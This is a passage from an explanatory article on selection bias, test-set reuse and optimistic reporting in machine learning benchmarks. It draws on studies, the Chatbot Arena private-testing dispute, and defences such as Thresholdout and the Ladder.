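Varma and Simon explain the result with a simplified version of the selection argument. Suppose k settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. If the estimates are independent, the probability that the lowest one falls below the true error is 1 − (1/2)^k, which is about 97% for five settings.

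Data with no signal are an extreme case, since only luck separates the settings. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) reports a much smaller bias on thirteen benchmark datasets, most of them real. The paper compares two procedures for a classifier with two hyperparameters. One tuned the classifier once on all the data and then cross-validated it with those settings fixed. The other tuned it again in every round of cross-validation, without using the held-out cases. Tuning once gave a lower estimated error on all thirteen datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, and the difference was statistically significant on eleven.

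A bias of about one percentage point can be larger than the differences between good methods. The largest bias, 1.19 points, was on a breast cancer dataset where three competing classifiers had error rates of 26.5%, 26.6% and 26.7% under an unbiased procedure. Anyone who tuned only one of the three in the biased way could easily have concluded that it was clearly the best.

Cawley and Talbot also found that selection can leave the developer with a worse model as well as an inflated score. They compared two versions of a classifier, a simple one with a single scale for all inputs and a flexible one with a separate scale for each. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse. On the 13-input heart dataset, it did better on the criterion used for tuning but misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. The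 extra settings gave the tuning process more ways to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

### An experiment with 36,000 models

These studies used small datasets and classifiers that are quick to train. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues measured how selection on the reported data affects neural networks, having already documented the practice in well-known image and language code. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and three tasks from GLUE: RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). They tested eight network architectures on each benchmark, which gave 40 pairs of architecture and benchmark.

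For each pair, they carried out 30 runs. Each run began with a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets. They then drew 30 hyperparameter configurations at random, trained a model with each, and recorded its accuracy on the validation and test sets. Under one rule they selected the model with the best validation accuracy, and under the other the model with the best test accuracy. In total they trained 8 × 5 × 30 × 30 = 36,000 models, which took about 8,000 hours on graphics processors.

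The measure is the test accuracy of the test-picked model minus that of the validation-picked model. This gap cannot be negative, because the test-picked model has the highest test accuracy of the 30 models both rules choose from. It is a good measure of selection bias because the validation and test sets were random halves of the same leftover data. Models picked on either half should therefore be equally good on average, so any average difference in their test scores is luck.

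| Benchmark | Test items per run (approx.) | Average gap across the eight architectures (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 |

All 40 gaps were positive, and they were generally larger where the test set was smaller. They were also well below what 30 independent, equally good variants would produce. The calculated gap for such variants is about 4.2 points on RTE, where accuracy is near 68%, and nearly half a point on CIFAR-10, where accuracy is near 94%. Two possible reasons are that models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes and that some configurations really are better than others. The gap was exactly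 zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, almost always because both rules had picked the same configuration. On MRPC, which has much smaller test sets, the gap was zero in only 13% of runs.

Fregonara and colleagues tuned the random seed along with other settings, but lucky starting values don't appear to explain the whole effect. They estimated that the seed accounted for only 16% to 28% of the variation in the gap.

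On CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues' new and harder set of 2,000 images, the CIFAR-10 models picked by validation score averaged 86.16% accuracy, and those picked by test score averaged 86.12%. The test-picked models had lost the small advantage they had on the original test images. Picking the best models on CIFAR-10.1 itself raised the average there to 86.55%, as expected when the same images are used to both pick and score models.

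### Effects on rankings

Fregonara and colleagues then asked whether such gaps would change a leaderboard. They ranked the eight architectures on each benchmark by average accuracy over the 30 runs and tried two scenarios.

In one scenario, a single architecture is tuned on the test set while its rivals keep their validation-tuned scores. Of the 40 models, 18 would then overtake at least one rival. On RTE, for instance, the language model BERT averaged 67.9% with validation tuning, which put it in fifth place. With test tuning it averaged 69.6%, which would have put it third. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Koleiev and colleagues of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. In that audit, a single model deliberately tuned on the test set rose into the top ranks.

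In the other scenario, all eight architectures tune on the test set, and only two of the 40 models overtake another. One change is on MRPC, between adjacent models 0.30 points apart, and the other is on CoLA, between adjacent models 0.14 points apart. The top model stays the same on all five benchmarks. Most of the inflation cancels out when the models are compared, because their scores all rise by a similar amount.

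These rankings use averages over 30 runs, and few published comparisons have that many. Within a single run, switching all eight architectures from tuning on validation data to tuning on test data reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. This is less than the ordinary variation between runs, since the order of 2.5 to 7.2 pairs differed between two runs with validation tuning.

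### What the experiment excuses

The results are a good reason not to discard a whole leaderboard because its entrants tuned on the test set. If they all did so to a similar extent, their ranking is probably about as reliable as it would have been without the tuning. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers who tune on the test set to say so, so that others can compare results obtained in the same way, but they stress that they do not want to make the practice normal.

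These results do not justify quoting the winning score as a forecast. Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation small relative to other noise because the average gap was below the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 pairs (all but four architectures on MRPC and one on RTE). That comparison is fair for a single run, but averaging over more runs reduces the noise without reducing the bias. On RTE, RoBERTa had a gap of 1.26 points and a standard deviation of 1.88. Over 30 runs, the standard error of its average falls to 0.34 points, while the gap stays at 1.26.

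The result from Fregonara and colleagues also doesn't justify comparing a method tuned on the test set with a baseline tuned on the validation set. In that scenario, 18 models moved up. A similar problem arises if both sides tune on the test set but one tries far more configurations. Fregonara and colleagues tried 30 configurations for every architecture, so their result provides little evidence about unequal effort.

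Even when two models are tuned with equal effort, their scores may not be inflated equally. On RTE, the inflation was 2.81 points for DistilBERT, a small model, and 1.26 for RoBERTa. Their ranking didn't change because they were more than 14 points apart. On CIFAR-10, the architectures differed so much, relative to the noise, that even one-sided tuning moved only one model in the ranking. But a new method and its closest competitor are often within a point of each other, so a difference in inflation could decide which one scores higher.

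Cawley and Talbot give a real example of a procedure that inflates one classifier's score more than another's. The procedure, which was popular for their thirteen datasets, tuned each classifier on the first five of a hundred random splits and then used the median settings for all hundred. On the heart dataset, this lowered one classifier's measured error by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27. The first classifier benefited significantly more on five of the thirteen datasets. Reuse of test cases was only part of the cause. The procedure still gave results that were too good on artificial data with no reuse, because taking the median of five settings evened out the mistakes of any single round of tuning.

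The most serious limit of the 2026 experiment is its use of random search, in which no configuration depends on the scores of earlier ones. Fregonara and colleagues chose it because the published code they had collected sampled configurations independently, but they acknowledge that manual tuning or Bayesian optimisation (which uses past scores to choose the next configuration) might produce larger gaps. When a developer uses each result to choose the next variant, this adaptive reuse can extract more information from a test set than the same number of blind guesses. The developer may also change the architecture or the data cleaning, neither of which varied in this search.

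The gaps could have been larger. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test items, accuracy rose to at least 98.9% in every case. Picking the best of 30 random configurations covered at most 9.6% of the distance from the uninflated score to that ceiling. They reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations, and its average gap remained small compared with the variation between runs. But they also enlarged the test set from about 736 items to 10,000, which reduces inflation, so the rerun doesn't isolate the effect of the extra attempts.

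## Choosing what to compare and what to report

A developer who keeps the best of 20 variants has fitted the method to the test. The developer usually also decides which datasets to include, which baselines to run and with what settings, which measure to use and which results to publish, and these choices can favour the method. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* describes how a developer can over-optimise a method for a study design and can also "overfit" the study design to the method.

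Choosing what to compare and what to report means selecting among noisy results, just as choosing a variant does. The only difference is that each attempt is now a combination of variant, dataset and measure, so the number of possible attempts is the number of variants times the number of datasets times the number of measures.

### A small example

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline and wins any single comparison with probability one half. The developer hopes to publish a table of three datasets in which the new method wins on all three.

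| What the developer can choose after seeing the results | Probability of three wins out of three |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (1/2)³ = 12.5% |
| The best of four variants | 1 − (7/8)⁴ ≈ 41% |
| Also either of two measures | 1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66% |
| Also any three of six datasets | 1 − (22/64)⁸ ≈ 99.98% |

In the last row, a variant needs to win on only three of the six datasets, and it wins on fewer than three with probability 22/64. The developer has four variants and two measures, so the developer fails only if all eight combinations do. There are 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 results in total, and readers see three of them.

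As in the best-of-twenty calculation, treating the attempts as independent exaggerates the effect. If all the variants and both measures always led to the same verdict, only the choice of datasets would help, and the probability would be 42/64, about 66%. Real cases should fall between 66% and 99.98%.

The choice of datasets can mislead even when the results aren't due to luck. A method may be better than its baseline on small datasets and worse on large ones. If the developer publishes only the results on small datasets, the method would win again on new cases from the same sources, but those wins would not support a claim about datasets in general. In the earlier notation, the error is in S − T, not in R − S.

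### How to make an ordinary classifier look superior

Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, openly carried out such a search on their own method, which had turned out not to work. The method predicts a patient's disease status from the activity of thousands of genes. It extends linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical technique that needs an estimate of how genes vary together. Data from a few dozen patients are not enough for a reliable estimate, so the new method also uses information from KEGG, a public database of genes that work together.

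During development the team had thought of ten further versions, which differed, for example, in how they handled genes that belong to no known group or to several. The team could also select genes by any of three tests and keep 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 of them, which made 12 possible settings. They had four public datasets.

They then imitated a researcher in search of a good result. For each dataset, they found the setting where the original version had the lowest cross-validated error, and then the best of the 11 versions in that setting. On the CLL dataset of 22 leukaemia patients, the original version's error ranged from 15.9% to 27.4% across the settings. In the setting where it was 15.9%, the best version had an error of 12.9%.

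As a check, Jelizarow and colleagues tested each winning combination of version and setting on the other three datasets. The last column below gives the lower error rate of two standard classifiers, nearest shrunken centroids and the support vector machine, calculated from the differences they report.

| Dataset | Patients | Error of the combination chosen on this dataset | Errors of the combinations chosen on the other three | Better of two standard classifiers |
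|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golub (leukaemia) | 72 | 2.5% | 2.9% to 7.9% | 2.1% |
| CLL (leukaemia) | 22 | 12.9% | 18.0% to 27.4% | 33.3% |
| Wang (breast cancer) | 286 | 34.2% | 34.5% to 38.4% | 34.1% |
| Singh (prostate cancer) | 102 | 7.8% | 11.5% to 15.2% | 10.0% |

On each of the four datasets, the combination chosen on that dataset had a lower error than any of the three chosen on the others. On the prostate data, the search changed the result from worse than the support vector machine's to better. On three of the datasets, every combination chosen on another dataset had a higher error than the better of the two standard classifiers, though taking the lower of two measured errors slightly favours the standard classifiers.

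CLL is the exception, and a researcher who published results for only that dataset could have reported less than half the error of either standard classifier. Jelizarow and colleagues think the tiny sample probably explains the favourable result. The result is less impressive when compared with a simpler form of discriminant analysis, which ignores correlations between genes. Its error on CLL was 18.4%, about the same as that of the best combination chosen elsewhere.

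These gaps don't measure selection bias alone, since the best way to handle genes may differ from one disease to another. Whatever the cause, a method's win on the dataset used for the search poorly predicted how it would compare on the next dataset.

The choice of baseline mattered just as much. On CLL, the tuned method's lead ranged from 1.7 to 26.9 points, depending on which of five existing methods it was compared with. A developer can usually find a respectable reason for any of these comparisons. A paper about discriminant analysis might include only methods of that family, and a paper about KEGG might compare only versions with and without the database. On CLL, the version without it did 8.3 points worse. Jelizarow and colleagues think it more likely that the version with the database won because it assumes fewer correlations, whatever their source, than because the database itself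 helps.

Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, lists several similar demonstrations by other researchers, including one by Ullmann and colleagues (2023) on clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups. According to Sauer, these researchers typically exploit the choice of data or the choice and implementation of the competing methods. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns in its subtitle of "spurious claims of superiority of any method" when methods are compared on simulated data, where the developer invents the data as well as the method.

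### How often new methods win

These demonstrations show what researchers can achieve with a determined search, but not how often they search. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky raised the problem of self-assessment in 2011. Sauer cites them to support the point that researchers have a strong interest in presenting their own methods as superior.

Published results fit that worry. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined articles on classification from seven journals and found 55 that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that it was worse than the methods it was compared with. A little more than a third claimed that the new method was better in general. The rest reported similar accuracy, and many of those reported another advantage, such as speed. Of the 12 articles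 that compared only existing methods, five named no clear winner.

Some of this is legitimate, because developers improve or abandon methods that lose, so the methods that reach a journal ought to be better than average. But Boulesteix and colleagues also point out that for more than ten years hundreds of papers had claimed that their methods outperformed existing classifiers on gene data, mostly based on a few small datasets. It is hard to believe that so many were right.

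### Measures and rankings

Even with the methods and datasets fixed, a ranking depends on how the researcher combines the scores. Suppose method A scores 81, 81 and 60 on three datasets and method B scores 80, 80 and 70. A wins on two of the three datasets, but B has the higher average, 76.7 against 74. Now suppose that A crashes on the third dataset. If the researcher leaves that dataset out, A wins on both of the others, but if the crash counts as a zero, A's average drops to 54, far below B's.

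In 2022, Nießl (who now publishes as Sauer) and colleagues reanalysed an existing comparison of methods under many such choices, including how to treat missing scores and how to derive a ranking, without changing the methods themselves. Sauer reports that the results varied with these choices and that a researcher could easily exploit the variation to get a favourable outcome. The same risk applies to comparisons by people who have no method of their own to promote, although they have less reason to prefer one outcome.

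Some measures are poor enough to hide real differences or suggest false ones. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gives examples from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a program can search for them. One popular score compares clusters of images with their true classes. Untrained networks with random starting values scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 on a dataset with about 20,000 classes, but between 14 and 24 on two datasets with about 200 classes.

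### Baselines that never had a chance

*Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* advises developers to compare a new method with the best existing ones, not with obsolete versions or with good methods at poor settings. Poor settings are the easiest problem to overlook. A developer may spend months tuning the new method and an afternoon on the baseline, perhaps leaving it at its default settings. The extra tuning can raise the new method's score both by finding better settings and by giving it more chances to do well by luck, neither of which is a merit of the underlying idea.

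Musgrave and colleagues found many such inequalities in metric learning. One widely cited paper from 2017 claimed huge gains over competitors, but it used a network called ResNet50, while the competitors had used GoogleNet, an older design. ResNet50 did better even before any metric learning. When both networks had been trained only on ImageNet, ResNet50's top result was a correct match for 48.7% of queries on a set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. On a set of car photographs, the figures were 43.5% and 33.9%.

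Other differences were harder to see. Some teams used a more effective cropping method on the training images than the one their papers described. The code for one 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which the paper does not mention. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on the bird photographs. Most papers also had no validation set and reported the best test accuracy seen during training.

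Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and image processing, and tuned each one's settings in the same way, using cross-validation instead of test scores. Papers over the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Under equal conditions, most methods performed similarly, and Musgrave and colleagues call the real improvement over time "marginal at best". They attribute much of this similarity to the tuning. A parallel study had searched only a small grid around each method's published settings, but Musgrave and colleagues searched more widely and found that this greatly reduced the differences between methods.

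Even when every method gets the same settings, the choice of settings can favor some methods over others. Musgrave and colleagues fixed the network's learning rate and used batches of 32 images for every method, which could hurt a method that needs larger batches. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the reported gains were too large than that the methods perform equally well. It also removed several faults at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the apparent progress came from weak baselines and how much from tuning on the test set.

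Programming errors can also favour the new method. Jelizarow and colleagues observe that researchers tend to accept a disappointing result from a competitor's software, but would search persistently for an error if their own method did badly. Testing on fresh data does not correct this bias, because the faulty baseline still contains the error.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A company can also gain from selection by testing many models and publishing only the best score. This was the subject of a 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of contests.

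Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the site under invented names. They ran 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. On the main leaderboard, they traced 10 private variants to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

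To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues treat each variant's score as the company's average plus a real difference in quality plus noise from the limited number of votes. If the real differences have standard deviation σ_true and the noise has standard deviation σ_noise, the best of N variants should exceed the average by roughly

√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N).

With 3,000 votes per model, the noise is about 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, where σ_true is zero, the formula gives 17.7 points. In their main simulation the variants differ in quality, and testing 20 of them raises the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the same paper gives a much larger effect, about 100 points from ten variants.)

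They also made real submissions. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the simulated gain depends on a spread in quality that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The operators' own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and they argued that even this disappears as new votes arrive. They added that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that their testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could use it.

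Because the published ranges overlap, the scores are weak evidence that the two copies really differed. If the ranges are ordinary 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But the complaint about selection still stands, because a company that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of noise.

A more important disagreement is over what counts as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that the simulation fails to separate choosing a better model from choosing a luckier one, and that choosing the better one is a benchmark's job. In an example that Singh and colleagues use, 50 variants have a real spread of 20 points. If the noise is 6.3 points, the winner's score should be about 47 points above the company's average, because the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean (less than √(2 ln N)). Only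 4 of those points are luck, and the other 43 are a real advantage with the site's voters that further votes would confirm.

On these assumptions, the operators are right that the winning score barely overstates how well the model will do in future votes. But Singh and colleagues are also right that private testing distorts comparisons between companies. In another of their simulations, a company with a weaker family of models tests several and overtakes a company that submits only one model from a stronger family, so the ranking would mislead a reader about which company trains better models.

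The real advantage may also be limited to the site's voters. In April 2025, LMArena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", that Meta should have made this clearer, and that the site was adding the publicly released version (quoted in Willison, 2025). The customised model's score was not a forecast of how the released version would perform.

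In their first reply, the operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the main problem, which is that a company could test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. Readers also never see the other models' scores, which would tell them something about the company's methods.

Some of the rules have since changed. LMArena initially promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated April 30, 2026, the site, now called Arena, marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. A company that wants a score before the general release must confirm in writing that the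 tested model is identical to the one it will release, and the site removes the model if it turns out to differ. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also promised to start sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard in July 2025.

Fresh votes reduce the luck in a winning score but may not eliminate it. If the site pools 3,000 earlier votes with 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the original inflation remains. Fresh votes also don't correct for unequal numbers of attempts. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every tested model's score permanently and to cap private testing, for instance at three variants at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a newer version of the policy, still allows multiple variants and sets no fixed limit. Under this policy, the site shares the variants' results privately with the company.

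### Preregistration and full reporting

Psychologists and medical researchers have faced the same problem with flexible analyses, and many now preregister their studies by depositing a dated plan before they see the results. For a comparison of methods, the plan would name the datasets, the baselines, the tuning effort for each method, the measure and the rule for ranking. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* says that this largely avoids selective reporting, as long as researchers document any later changes. Changes can be legitimate, for example when the planned measure works badly for every method. In the example above, a plan that fixed everything would bring the probability of a clean sweep back down from 99.98% to 12.5%.

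But a developer can choose a favourable design at the outset. Someone who knows that the new method struggles with large datasets can register a study of small ones and follow the plan. The date on the plan proves that the choice came before the registered results, but the datasets may still be unrepresentative. The developer may well have learned what suits the method from earlier experiments that the plan doesn't mention.

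Preregistration is also harder to verify for methods than for medicine. Researchers register the plan for a clinical trial before the patients' outcomes exist. Most benchmark data are already public, so a developer can run the whole comparison in an evening and then register it. A plan is more convincing if it covers data that nobody could have scored yet. A plan also cannot guarantee that every method is tuned competently. It can require 50 tuning runs for each, but the developer will still know better which settings are worth trying for the new method than for the others.

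Full reporting means publishing the losing results along with the winning ones. Sauer proposes that researchers systematically report and analyse how the outcome changes across different versions of a study. If all 48 results in the small example were published, readers would see that the new method lost about half the time, and they could allow for the number of attempts. Full reporting is difficult because development is long and untidy. Jelizarow and colleagues note that researchers often try variants one after another over several months, pick up more ideas at conferences, and may forget some of the early failures. Even a complete report would omit a strong baseline that the developer never tried.

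When a developer's choice of datasets is one-sided, stating clearly which data the claim covers may help more than a dated plan. Sauer notes that researchers who base simulations on real data typically use only one or two datasets and often give no clear reason for choosing them. Sauer recommends that they first say which kinds of data their conclusions are meant to cover, then systematically select datasets that represent those kinds. A developer who registers only small datasets would then have to limit any claimed advantage to small datasets, and readers with large ones would know that the claim doesn't cover their data.

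## What happens when a whole field reuses one benchmark

A developer who follows a registered plan exactly may still rely on other people's scores on the same test set. Published scores influence which designs researchers copy, which they abandon and what they try next. Through this adaptive reuse, the test items help shape later models, even if no model trains on them. Fregonara and colleagues found mild inflation from a random search, in which earlier scores did not guide later choices.

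A team that copies another's published settings, such as the learning rate in the earlier example, inherits some dependence on the test items. A third team sees both teams' scores and builds on them, and so on. By the hundredth model, the design may reflect a hundred small pieces of information about the same items. Only some of that information holds for images outside the test set.

### How much data adaptive reuse requires

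For models that researchers fix before anyone draws the test items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. The probability that a given model's score on n items is wrong by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). With k models, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large:

2k exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this equal to a tolerable risk δ and solving for n gives

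n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

A test set needs about 13,200 items to give 95% confidence that the scores of 1,000 models are all within two points of their true values, and about 21,900 items for a million models. Because the required number of items grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, a field could use the same test set for a very long time.

The calculation fails once a model depends on earlier scores, because Hoeffding's inequality requires each model to be independent of the test items. One fix is to count every model the researchers might have submitted under any sequence of scores. If each score can take 1,000 values, there are 1,000 possible second models, a million possible third models, and so on. The logarithm of the total grows in proportion to k, the number of models submitted, and so does the number of test items required.

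Organisers can reduce the number of test items they need by adding carefully chosen noise to the scores they release. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), the number of items needed to answer k adaptive queries at a fixed accuracy then grows with √k, and no scheme can do better in the worst case. Going from 1,000 queries to a million multiplies √k by about 32, whereas the formula for fixed models requires only 65% more items.

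### Beating chance on coin flips

As a worst case, suppose the organisers of a contest choose the answers to its 4,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. No method can be right more than half the time on new questions. A contestant submits 1,000 random answer sheets and sees the score of each. The scores have a standard error of 0.79 points, so the best sheet will score about 52.6% through selection bias alone.

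The contestant can get much more out of the same scores by combining the sheets. First the contestant discards every sheet that scored below 50%. The 500 or so that remain are right about 50.6% of the time on average. Then, for each question, the contestant gives the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave. Each sheet's advantage is tiny, but the votes add up, and the combined sheet will score about

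Φ(0.80 × √(500/4,000)) ≈ 61%.

On new questions it would still score 50%. Only this final submission depended on any earlier score.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a boosting attack, in which someone submits many sets of random labels, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. They prove that the gain in public score grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels used for the public score. They simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking, and the attacker did not need to know which. The public score became strongly inflated, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

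A careful researcher can do something similar by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, another 10,000 set aside for checking (the holdout), and 10,000 measurements of each case. The measurements and labels were random. The analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that showed a similar correlation in the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%.

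The analyst's mistake was to use the same holdout to confirm each measurement and to compute the final score. Confirming measurements on separate data looks like good practice, and a holdout of 10,000 cases is large, but the final score should have been computed on data that had not been used to choose the measurements. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validating the correlations would not have helped, because the analyst would still have chosen the measurements and evaluated the classifier on the same data.

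### Revealing less about the test set

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues is an algorithm, called Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set without restriction. When the analyst requests a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, Thresholdout computes it on both sets and compares the results.

- If the two values differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training value, which the analyst already knew.
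- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst therefore learns very little about the holdout except when a result from the training data fails to hold there. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that barely depend on any single person's record. Here, the answers barely depend on any single test case. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the number allowed to reveal overfitting, so an analyst can ask very many questions as long as few of them reveal it.

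In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented overfitting and estimated accuracy to within its threshold of four points. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 measurements carried real information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. These results show that the idea can work at a practical size, but the formal guarantee does not apply to them because Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires.

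Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests, where participants mainly want to know who is ahead. The organisers choose a step size η and, stated in terms of accuracy, the Ladder works as follows.

1. Score the new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the published best by more than η, publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

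With a step of one point and a published best of 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% gets the reply "80%", and one that scores 81.3% gets "81%". Because the published best can rise only about a hundred times, far fewer sequences of replies are possible than with exact scores. The error of the published best is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for a ranking that releases exact scores. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scheme can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder's upper bound is consistent with the √k requirement because the Ladder does not estimate the accuracy of every submission, and contestants who fail to raise the published best never learn how close they came.

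The step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It requires the improvement to exceed one standard error of the question-by-question difference between the two submissions. The boosting attack inflated this version's scores only slightly. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest about photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary system. That contest had shown little overfitting, so although the Ladder did no harm there, the result is not evidence that it was needed.

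The Ladder also has known weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

If researchers behaved like the attacker, scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would be nearly meaningless by now. Recht and colleagues built new test sets to check for this. They drew CIFAR-10 candidates from the same larger collection of tiny images as the original, and ImageNet candidates from the photo site Flickr, restricted to a similar period. Following the original labelling instructions, they collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then scored models from about a decade of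 research on the new images.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing image classifiers on new test sets, collected by closely following the original procedures. Compared with the original test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
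|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older technique) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| ImageNet, a 152-layer ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |

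The models' rankings barely changed on the new test sets, and accuracy dropped less for the more accurate models. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.69 extra points on the new one. On ImageNet, the figure was 1.11. If years of tuning had increasingly inflated scores on the old test sets, the more accurate models would have dropped more.

The best models have smaller drops partly because a model that is right 98% of the time has few easy images left to lose. One way to allow for this is to convert each accuracy p into the value x for which Φ(x) = p. The best CIFAR-10 model then falls from 2.14 to 1.70, and the random-features model from 1.06 to 0.62. Both lose about 0.45, so the two models seem to have faced the same increase in difficulty, with no extra loss for the more heavily tuned one.

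Recht and colleagues also attribute the drops to slightly harder images. When they included only the easiest images from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a bias in how the replication had matched the quality of the old and new images. After they corrected it, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Any inflation from reusing the ImageNet images is part of that remainder, along with all other causes.

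Comparing models can reveal inflation only if the inflation grew over time. If every model, early or late, had gained half a point from tuning on the old images, the rankings and the slope would be the same as if none had.

### Public and final rankings on Kaggle

Competitions allow a more direct measurement of how reusing a test set inflates scores. Kaggle, a platform that has hosted machine learning contests since 2010, divides each test set into two parts. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but the final ranking depends on their scores on the private part, which are hidden until the end. If the split is random, the average difference between a submission's two scores estimates how much reusing the public part inflated the public score.

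In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared the public and private leaderboards of over a hundred Kaggle contests. The contests covered many kinds of data and model, and many participants had repeatedly checked their progress on the public part of the test data. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary adaptive reuse does limited harm, because it doesn't depend on recreating an old dataset accurately. But it covers contests that last for months, not a benchmark that a field uses for ten years.

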